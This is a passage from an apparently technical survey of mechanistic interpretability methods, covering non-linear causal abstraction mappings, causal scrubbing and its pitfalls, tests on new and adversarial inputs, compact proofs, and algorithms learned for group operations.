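DAS allows only rotations, but causal abstraction in general allows any invertible function. A flexible enough function can carry out part of the algorithm itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on the equality task. In their example, a system stores `left` and computes the final answer from all four items in one step, without ever storing `right`. But the answer is true exactly when `left` and `right` agree, so a mapping can compute `right` by checking whether `left` agrees with the answer.

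On (A, A, B, C), the system stores "true" for `left` and "false" for the answer, and the mapping translates these values into `left` true and `right` false. If we replace `left` with a donor's false value, both variables are false, so the mapping translates them back into an answer of "true", as the two-stage algorithm predicts. Every such swap succeeds, even though the mapping, not the system, is comparing the two relations.

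*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when two models agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not establish which part of the network represents each variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the mapping may be any invertible function of each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

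- **Countable inputs:** the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- **No lost information:** different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** from every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
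- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

The result covers interventions built from values that actual inputs produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice. In outline, the proof treats the mapping as an enormous lookup table. No layer loses information, so an activation identifies its input. A single real number can encode the whole input, so the mapping can store it in every coordinate. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The mapping can send this combination to any unused activation, so we can choose one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

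Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely lose no information. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations in their equality network. But the theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from data.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

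To see what is learnable, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network whose size they could vary. On the hierarchical equality task, this non-linear mapping reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. In trained networks, it was close to perfect in all three layers. With rotations, the score had dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the two relations, but this drop disappeared with the non-linear mapping.

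One algorithm, the rival that stores only the first item, stayed near 50% on test data even with the non-linear mapping. When the researchers trained the mapping on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it exceeded 99% on those same examples. They conclude that the mapping could memorise a short list of examples but was probably too small for the complicated function required.

The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first name or the second. With non-linear mappings, IIA was 100% in models with random weights. It was also high in the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

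The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Simpler mappings suffice as training proceeds, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to read. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear mappings, but say they cannot justify it formally.

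### Restricting the mapping to linear functions

A natural response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode features in directions or flat subspaces of their activations. One reason to expect this is that later layers can readily use any weighted combination of neurons. Researchers have located variables this way for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks, but they looked only for linear encodings.

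Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a non-linear exception in small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Some features need more than one dimension. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, but a linear mapping can still isolate them because a plane can contain the circle.

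The best support for restricting the mappings to linear ones comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Let p, q and r be three comparisons, each true or false. The expressions "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always have the same value but use different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first expression in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. With linear mappings, the right algorithm had an essentially perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear mappings, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores could not be used to identify which algorithm a network used.

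Restricting the search to linear mappings makes a low score ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or its encoding may not be linear. The restriction also does not rule out every false positive. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear, and linear mappings sometimes had a higher IIA than the Pythia model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation also limits the size of the linear maps, so that they cannot amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

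### Requiring new inputs, or charging for complexity

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They say that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that a mapping can match to it, because the mapping gives real control over the output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network does on untested inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help predict this.

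The IOI experiments partly support this. The perfect scores for random weights came from new test sentences that used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names outside that set, the mapping failed on the random network. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

This response works only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that exposes memorising. New inputs of the same kind are not enough. In the equality and three-comparison tasks, every test input was made of freshly drawn random vectors, yet non-linear mappings still fitted untrained networks and wrong algorithms.

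The remaining option is to allow complex mappings but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough classifier can learn a variable that the network doesn't use. Some compared each probe with one trained on a control task, others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe. These approaches all rely on the assumptions that the network's own encoding is simpler than a contrived one and that there is a sensible way to trade complexity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say the debate about probes never settled how to make that trade-off, and they don't propose a way to make it for mappings.

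### What to ask of a learned mapping

None of these restrictions is sufficient alone, so a reader should look for several kinds of evidence:

- **The whole search.** The study should report the type of mapping, the number of dimensions, and how many sites and random seeds the researchers tried. A score of 0.95 from one direction at a site chosen in advance is much stronger than the same score from half the dimensions at the best of 50 sites.
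- **Test inputs with new content.** New sentences should contain new names or objects, and the researchers should have chosen the site and dimensions without using them.
- **The same search on rivals and on random weights.** If an equally flexible mapping fits another algorithm, or an untrained copy of the network, the score is poor evidence that training produced this algorithm.
- **The network's ordinary accuracy.** If the network answers 70% of questions correctly but the swaps give the predicted answer 95% of the time, the mapping may be solving part of the task.
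- **Swaps of the whole component and of the connected part.** If a direction has a large effect but the component that contains it has none, the swap has probably activated an unused pathway.
- **A second route to the same place.** The direction should also make sense given what later components read, as the residual-stream direction did for the Name Movers' attention.

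## Randomising everything the explanation calls irrelevant

An explanation of a network implies that some things don't matter. If a head records only whether the first two items match, its activation on an input where they match could be replaced with its activation on any other such input without changing the answer. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes every replacement of this kind that the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method.

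### The procedure

The researcher supplies a graph of the network's computation, a high-level algorithm, and a mapping between the two, which doesn't have to say how to translate activations into values. One run, for one base input, works like this:

1. Start at the output. For each part that feeds it and matters, according to the explanation, pick a random donor input that gives the matching variable the same value as the base does.
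2. Move to that part and treat its donor as the new base. Pick further donors for the parts that feed it, and continue back to the input.
3. Wherever the explanation calls something irrelevant, take its activation from an input drawn at random from the whole dataset.
4. Run the network's computations on the assembled activations and record the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer for the original base.

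The researcher repeats this for many base inputs and averages the losses.

In an example adapted from one by Redwood, the network has to determine whether at least one of the first two numbers in a list of three is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, are supposedly irrelevant. The base input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "true".

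| Part | What its donor must share | Donor | What the part receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is over 3, as in the base | (8, 0, 4) | The outputs of A, B and C |
| A | The first number is over 3, as in D's donor | (4, 1, 9) | (4, 6, 3) |
| B | The second number is not over 3, as in D's donor | (7, 2, 6) | (9, 2, 1) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 3, 5) | (1, 3, 5) |

A receives only the 4 from its donor. The 6 and the 3 come from a random input because, according to the explanation, A doesn't use them. B's 9 and 1 are random for the same reason. If the explanation is right, A's check for a number over 3 succeeds, B's fails, and D correctly outputs "true". B's check would have succeeded in an ordinary run on the base, but one success is enough for D to output "true".

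Suppose A really checks whether the first number is over 3 and the second is not. The network still answers every list correctly, because B handles lists where both are over 3. But in this run A receives (4, 6, 3), so its check fails. B's check fails too, and D wrongly outputs "false". If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, this error occurs in 14.4% of runs.

When several irrelevant activations feed the same part, Redwood's procedure takes them all from one random input. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explains that taking each from a different random input would make the result depend on how the researcher drew the graph, for example on whether an attention layer counts as one part or eight.

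### Loss recovered

Redwood reports the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the intact network's average loss, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after the replacements. L_shuffled is the intact network's loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs, which makes the answers unrelated to the network's outputs. If the three losses are 1, 2 and 4, the score is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or 67%.

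Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method, that this number is not really a fraction. If the replacements make the network confidently wrong more often than shuffling does, and the scrubbed loss rises to 5, the score is −33%. If the replacements remove something that was hurting performance, and the loss falls to 0.5, the score is 117%. The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, so leaving them out of an explanation as irrelevant could raise its score.

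### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and its nesting depth never falls below zero. For example, "())(" has two of each, but its depth is −1 after the third character, so it is unbalanced. In the researchers' explanation, two attention heads compare the number of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks the depth.

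This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers' earlier analysis had suggested that the two counting heads also reject any sequence that starts with a closing parenthesis, and adding this check raised the score to 93%. They then added claims about where the heads get their information.

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, with the improved counting check | 93% |
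| Also: the counting heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses | 88% |
| Also: the depth head combines a separate check from each position | 84% |
| Both additions | 72% |

The scores fall because more specific claims permit more replacements. A single run of the final version combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either missing some routes or misdescribing what the heads respond to.

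The 72% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored its input could score higher. The intact network's loss was 0.0003, the shuffled loss was 4.30 and the scrubbed loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57 and score 87% on the same scale. The researchers replied that the scrubbed network is still very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that they would expect it to do much better than a constant guess if they recalibrated its confidence. That is plausible, but it also means that the 72% is not the share of the mechanism they had explained.

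### Continuing a repeated sequence

The second application was to induction, in which a language model that has seen token A followed by token B often predicts B when A occurs again. An attention head computes a query at the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match. In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer then uses A as its query, finds the token whose key records that A came before it, and copies B.

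*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLP blocks. Its percentages use a different zero point, which is the loss when the induction heads' outputs come from another input (0.213). The intact model's loss (0.160) is 100%. The researchers scrubbed the inputs to the query, key and value separately, then all together.

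| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replace the exemption with a claim about three of them | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
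| 5. Describe when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account did worst on the query, which depends on much more than the current token. The first refinement allows for the many first-layer heads that, on average, attend partly to the current or previous token. The second allows the model to match a longer sequence before it copies. The third involves four heads, three that attend to earlier copies of the current token and the previous-token head.

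The fourth refinement adds the claim that the three copy-finding heads act as if they attended only to the current token. The change lowered the score from 91% to 86%, but the researchers preferred this version because it is more specific about what the heads do. Their preference was reasonable because an explanation that treats nothing as irrelevant permits no replacements and always scores 100%, so a score means little unless we know how much the explanation rules out. The fifth adds that the previous-token head behaves differently around certain tokens, such as quotation marks.

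These refinements are mostly claims about which routes carry information, not about what the model computes from it. The researchers also chose each refinement after seeing the previous scores, so the explanation that scored 89% was fitted to the test. The standard account's score of 35% is more informative because that account came from earlier work. The score shows that the account leaves out much of what these heads use, at least in this model.

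### Errors that cancel

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. It often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, the scrubbed loss rose as they made the explanation's order less like the real one. But they also built false explanations that passed the test perfectly.

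In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program computes the correct sum and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. Under the false explanation, the last number is irrelevant, so the test can replace it at random.

| List | Right answer | Last number after replacement | Program's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | 8 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
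| (3, 4, 1) | 8 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| (3, 4, −1) | 6 | −1 | 8 | 2 |
| (3, 4, −1) | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss, even though half of the replacements changed the answer. This can happen only if the program makes mistakes that some replacements correct, so the risk is greater for networks that perform badly on the task.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. In this example, the average absolute change in error is 1, which exposes the problem. Other researchers suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original outputs.

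The appendix defends using the average by arguing that some of a network's behaviour is noise. If every output had to match, an explanation would have to cover the noise too, even for a network with random weights. One critic replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a great deal on another. Matching the average is therefore enough when the claim is about why a network does well on a particular dataset, but someone who claims to know how the network produces each answer should have to match the individual outputs.

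### Explanations the test cannot tell apart

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, so two explanations that permit the same replacements get the same score. For example, if the sentences about a doctor in a dataset are exactly the ones that contain "he", then the explanations "this head detects 'doctor'" and "this head detects 'he'" permit the same replacements.

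An explanation can also pass because it is too vague. If it represents sorting as a single variable, it will pass whichever sorting method the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues point out that readers easily overlook this when one method seems obvious. To test the claim that the network uses quicksort, a researcher has to give quicksort's intermediate results their own variables. The explanation will then probably fail if the network uses another method.

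The test also requires donor inputs with exactly the same value of the variable. If the variable is continuous, or is a rare combination of names at particular positions, the dataset may contain no other input with that value. The input can then only be its own donor, so that part of the explanation goes untested.

Another problem, which Chan and colleagues rank among the most serious in theory, is that researchers may rewrite the network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs. For instance, they may split a head's output into a predicted part and an error. Such rewriting made the induction tests possible. But a researcher could also rewrite the entire network as a lookup table, and an explanation of the table would give no information about the network's own steps.

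More specific claims can even raise the score for bad reasons. In the parentheses network, an early description of the depth head recovered 77% of the loss. When the researchers split each position's activations into several terms and drew these from different inputs, the score rose to 84%. Mixing the terms had diluted signals that the explanation described wrongly. The researchers rejected the higher score because the same explanation also permits drawing all the terms from the same input, which brings the score back to 77%.

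One proposal is to let an adversary add whatever detail to the explanation changes the scrubbed loss most. In the parentheses example, the adversary would require the terms to be drawn together. In the addition example, an adversary who could pick the worst permitted donor for each list would always replace −1 with 1 and leave 1 unchanged, which raises the average error from 2 to 3.

### Comparison with interchange interventions

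In causal scrubbing, each donor preserves the value that matters under the explanation, so performance should always stay the same if the explanation is correct. An interchange intervention can also change that value.

The example with three numbers shows the difference. Suppose A checks whether the first number is over 3, B checks whether the second is, and the network outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under a false explanation with the same two checks, the network outputs "true" only if exactly one succeeds. The two rules agree on every list in the dataset because the first two numbers are never both over 3.

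The false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Both checks take their values from the donor chosen for D, which has at most one number over 3, so the two checks never succeed together. For an interchange intervention, we take (8, 0, 4) as the base and replace B's activation with its value on (1, 7, 2). Both checks now succeed, and the network outputs "true". The explanation predicts "false", so it fails.

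Causal scrubbing can catch errors that interchange interventions miss. An interchange intervention usually leaves activations outside the mapping at their base values, so a component that the explanation omits can still contribute to the behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with random ones. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) likewise shows that each method it compares accepts some explanations that another rejects. A careful study of a small network could use both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions.

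### Cost and later use

Running both is harder in a large network because causal scrubbing visits each part once for every route between the output and the input that passes through it. If an explanation has 10 layers of three variables, and each variable depends on all three in the layer before, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes from the output to the first layer. With 20 layers there are about 3.5 billion. Redwood's researchers confirm that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

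In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, attributes its limited use mainly to its being moderately annoying to implement and making explanations look bad, rather than to the computation it requires. He thinks the explanations deserve to look bad, and that interpretability researchers pay too little attention to whether their explanations are faithful. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results.

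Another early commenter worried that the method's standard for a circuit is too strict. But Shlegeris has also said he was wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant, and he could not tell whether an explanation with a middling score was mostly right or basically useless. No one has established what score makes an explanation good enough to rely on.

Other researchers have used causal scrubbing or similar tests on small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well. There is little sign of wider use since. In October 2025, the Alignment Forum's *Causal Scrubbing* page still listed Redwood's own posts and the critique by Scheurer and colleagues as the most relevant, although a forum page is weak evidence about research published elsewhere. The studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed in earlier sections mostly use interchange interventions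 or resample everything outside a circuit, without choosing donors recursively. Causal scrubbing helped inspire ACDC, the automated search method that Geng and colleagues were still evaluating in 2026.

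## Predicting behaviour on inputs not used to find the explanation

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both start from inputs the researcher already has. An explanation of how a network works should also predict the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. How strongly a correct prediction supports the explanation depends on how the researcher chose those inputs. New inputs of the same kind as the old ones are the easiest test. Inputs of a different kind are harder, and inputs chosen to produce a mismatch between the explanation's predictions and the network's behaviour are harder still. The strictest test is a proof that covers every possible input.

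### New inputs of the same kind

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the network's behaviour on 300 inputs drawn at random. If it were wrong on 1% or more of such inputs, the chance of 300 correct predictions would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the explanation is wrong on less than 1% of inputs from the same source. The test does not establish the error rate on inputs from other sources, and it cannot rule out rarer errors.

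*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used test inputs to score explanations written by language models. Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a formula that imitates it. Liu and Yang compared the formula with the network on 5,000 test inputs using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average.

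| Network size | What the model could use | Planted relationship recovered | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 weights | The weights, no tools | 12 of 12 runs | 0.41–0.89 |
| 3,457 weights | The weights, no tools | 4 of 6 | 0.33–0.88 |
| 3,457 weights | A calculator and the weights | 6 of 6 | 0.92–0.96 |
| 38,401 weights | A calculator and the weights | 6 of 6 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 38,401 weights | A calculator and the network's predictions | 6 of 6 | 0.96–0.98 |

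A formula counted as recovering the relationship if it had the right direction and at least half the right strength. An explanation can meet this standard and still predict the network badly. For example, one of the successes in the first row has an R² of only 0.41.

The failures on the 3,457-weight networks happened because GPT-6 Astra could not carry out the calculations it had planned without a calculator. Instead, it worked out how the prediction changes around one typical patient and assumed that the same changes apply to everyone. Its description was correct for that patient but wrong for many others.

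The last two rows show that looking at the weights did not help once the model could run calculations. The formulas describe no intermediate stages, so an explanation does not have to be hierarchical to predict new outputs well.

### Inputs of a different kind

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks simplified in this way still match the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network must find the most recent one still open.

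The researchers then reduced the queries and keys of the second layer's attention head to four dimensions. On new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified network almost always made the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone relying on an explanation of only those four dimensions would therefore have wrongly expected the original to fail on many of these sequences.

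Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention, normally spread over several tokens, with attention to only the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on both old and new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more than ten deep, so a match on one kind of unfamiliar input did not guarantee a match on another.

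Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, and the difference was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. For repeated names, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. There was no gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

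One likely reason for these gaps is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most across the inputs used to build it. A feature that matters only for unusual inputs may vary little across ordinary ones, and then the simplification discards it.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

An explanation can agree with a network at a high rate simply because the network is good at its task. If a network answers 95% of questions correctly, the explanation "it applies the correct rule" agrees with it 95% of the time and predicts none of its mistakes. Researchers should report agreement separately for the inputs the network gets wrong. An explanation that predicts which wrong answer the network will give has much stronger support, because there are usually many wrong answers the network could have given.

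The bracket networks made enough mistakes for such a comparison, since they were only about 75% accurate on sequences nested more than ten deep. When the original network chose the wrong bracket at moderate depths, its attention tended to fall on a bracket two levels too high or too low. A version simplified to eight dimensions made the same kind of mistake. The activations differ clearly between odd and even depths, which may explain why a network confuses brackets two levels apart.

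Beyond a depth of ten, the original network and its simplified version attended to different wrong brackets. The simplified version also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. It could explain some of the original's mistakes at familiar depths, but not those at unfamiliar ones.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

An average score can hide a small group of inputs on which an explanation fails badly. To find such inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits, including the IOI circuit. For each task they combined 1,000 base inputs with 1,000 donor inputs, which supplied the activations for the parts of the model outside the circuit. They measured how much the circuit's output probabilities differed from the full model's, using a divergence that is zero when the two are identical.

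| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs look ordinary. In one, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model strongly favours "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer is "them". For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs share a donor, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", although the base function has no such parameter.

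The Greater-Than circuit did best. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. These cases were also predictable, because they combine a base year late in the century, such as 1694, which allows only a few endings, with a donor year ending in 01, which allows almost all of them.

The divergences are hard to interpret. In two of the ten worst IOI cases, the circuit's top answer is still the right name, even though a divergence above 13 should mean that the circuit gave that name almost no probability. Comparing top answers therefore gives safer evidence.

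uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the IOI circuit become active when the object is romantic, because six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace. The list is weak support for this. It contains only six different base sentences, and three of them are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, moreover, the right answer is a woman's name and the donor contains only men's names, so the pattern may have more to do with gender. Varying the objects and the names separately would help to decide.

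Donors that mention different objects and places are a fair test, even though the circuit's discoverers kept these the same. Their explanation gives objects and places no role in choosing the name, so changing them should not worsen the results. The averages improved with matched donors, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the average.

This was still a random sample, and a search that deliberately changed the inputs to increase the disagreement would be a more severe test. The million pairs also reuse the same 1,000 base inputs, so they provide much less evidence about rare failures than a million separate inputs would.

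### Using the explanation to prove a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that covers every possible input. The researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a proof supports the explanation only if it takes much less computation and its bound is close to the true accuracy.

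Suppose a network receives two different whole numbers from 1 to 100, x and y, and decides whether x is larger. It computes f(x) + g(y) and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The explanation is that f(x) is roughly x and g(y) is roughly −y, so the total is roughly x − y. There are 9,900 possible inputs, but we can test the explanation with 200 comparisons, 100 between f(x) and x and 100 between g(y) and −y.

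If the largest errors are 0.3 for f and 0.4 for g, the total is always within 0.7 of x − y. The two numbers differ by at least 1, so the network is always right and the guaranteed accuracy is 100%.

If the largest errors are 0.8 and 0.9, the total could be off by 1.7, so the guarantee falls to the 9,702 of 9,900 pairs (98%) that differ by 2 or more. The answers for the other 198 pairs may all be right as well, since the largest errors might never occur together, but the proof is based on the worst case, in which they do.

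Gross and colleagues applied this reasoning to 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP blocks. According to the explanation, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
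|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method separates where the head attends from what it copies. The researchers proved that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so there are far fewer cases to check. The third method also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and it assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

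The guarantee partly measures how good the explanation is. The same kind of proof gave better guarantees for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. But the guarantee also depends on how skilfully the researchers construct the proof. Without one technique for bounding sums, the third method guaranteed only 34.9%, although the explanation was the same.

The explanation also predicts some of the networks' mistakes. Copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6, so the networks may fail on inputs made up entirely of smaller numbers. There are about 2,400 of these, or 0.014% of all inputs. The networks get 0.08% of inputs wrong on average, so most of the mistakes must have another cause.

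The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the head's weight matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. This happened within a single layer, so the problem would probably be much worse in a large language model.

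### Modular addition and its two algorithms

Compact proofs later helped settle a dispute about networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a clock hand. The simplest case is modular addition, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda and co-authors studied a network that adds on a clock with 113 hours. As Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe the result, the network turns each number a into an angle ωₖa, where ωₖ = 2πk/113, and does so for several whole numbers k, called frequencies. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The hidden layer combines these into the cosine and sine of ωₖ(a + b). The score for each possible answer c is then roughly

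Σₖ cos(ωₖ(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

Other researchers later found that networks can learn a second algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, describe a version in which each frequency contributes

|cos(ωₖ(a − b)/2)| · cos(ωₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor appears because the network adds the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. To add 1 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, it finds the direction halfway between them, which is 2 o'clock, and doubles it to get 4. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so they cancel and that frequency gives no information about the answer. The network needs other frequencies to handle these cases.

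The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. The first gives the right answer the same score whatever a and b are, while the second gives it a lower score when a and b are nearly opposite each other at many of the frequencies.

### Reordering five items: matrices or cosets

A harder case is the group of all 120 ways to reorder five items. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

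Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, a and b, and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c. The trace is largest for the right answer. The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

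The network they studied most closely used two representations. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is a single number, 1 or −1, that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They propose that each neuron helps check one fact about the combined reordering, such as whether the item in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first reordering moves this item to some place i. The second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so the item from place 5 ends up there only if i = j.

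In an example based on theirs, the first reordering contributes 2(i − 3) to the neuron and the second contributes 2(3 − j), for a total of 2(i − j). The neuron is active when this total is positive, and another neuron, whose contributions have the opposite signs, is active when the total is negative. If neither is active, i = j and the item is in place 1. Repeating this for all 25 combinations of starting and final places identifies the reordering. The reorderings that move the item in place 5 to the same place form a set called a coset, and the networks also use cosets based on more complicated properties.

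Chughtai and colleagues had offered four lines of evidence for the matrix account. Stander and colleagues answered each of them.

| Evidence | What Chughtai and colleagues found | Reply by Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The traces explain 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores | Counting the cosets shared by two reorderings gives scores that correlate with the traces |
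| Input and output weights | The two representations account for nearly all the variation in the input weights and 94% in the output weights | Cosets produce the same pattern, and only the 1 or −1 representation appears as a lookup table |
| Hidden neurons | The product matrix can be recovered almost exactly from the activations | They found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond multiplying 1 and −1 |
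| Ablation | Removing the 4 × 4 product raises the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing | The same weights matter in the coset account |

The first reply is convincing. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is one less than the number of items that the candidate answer and the right answer put in the same place. The right answer scores 4 and any wrong answer at most 2. A network that multiplies matrices would therefore rank the answers in the same order as one that counts matching places.

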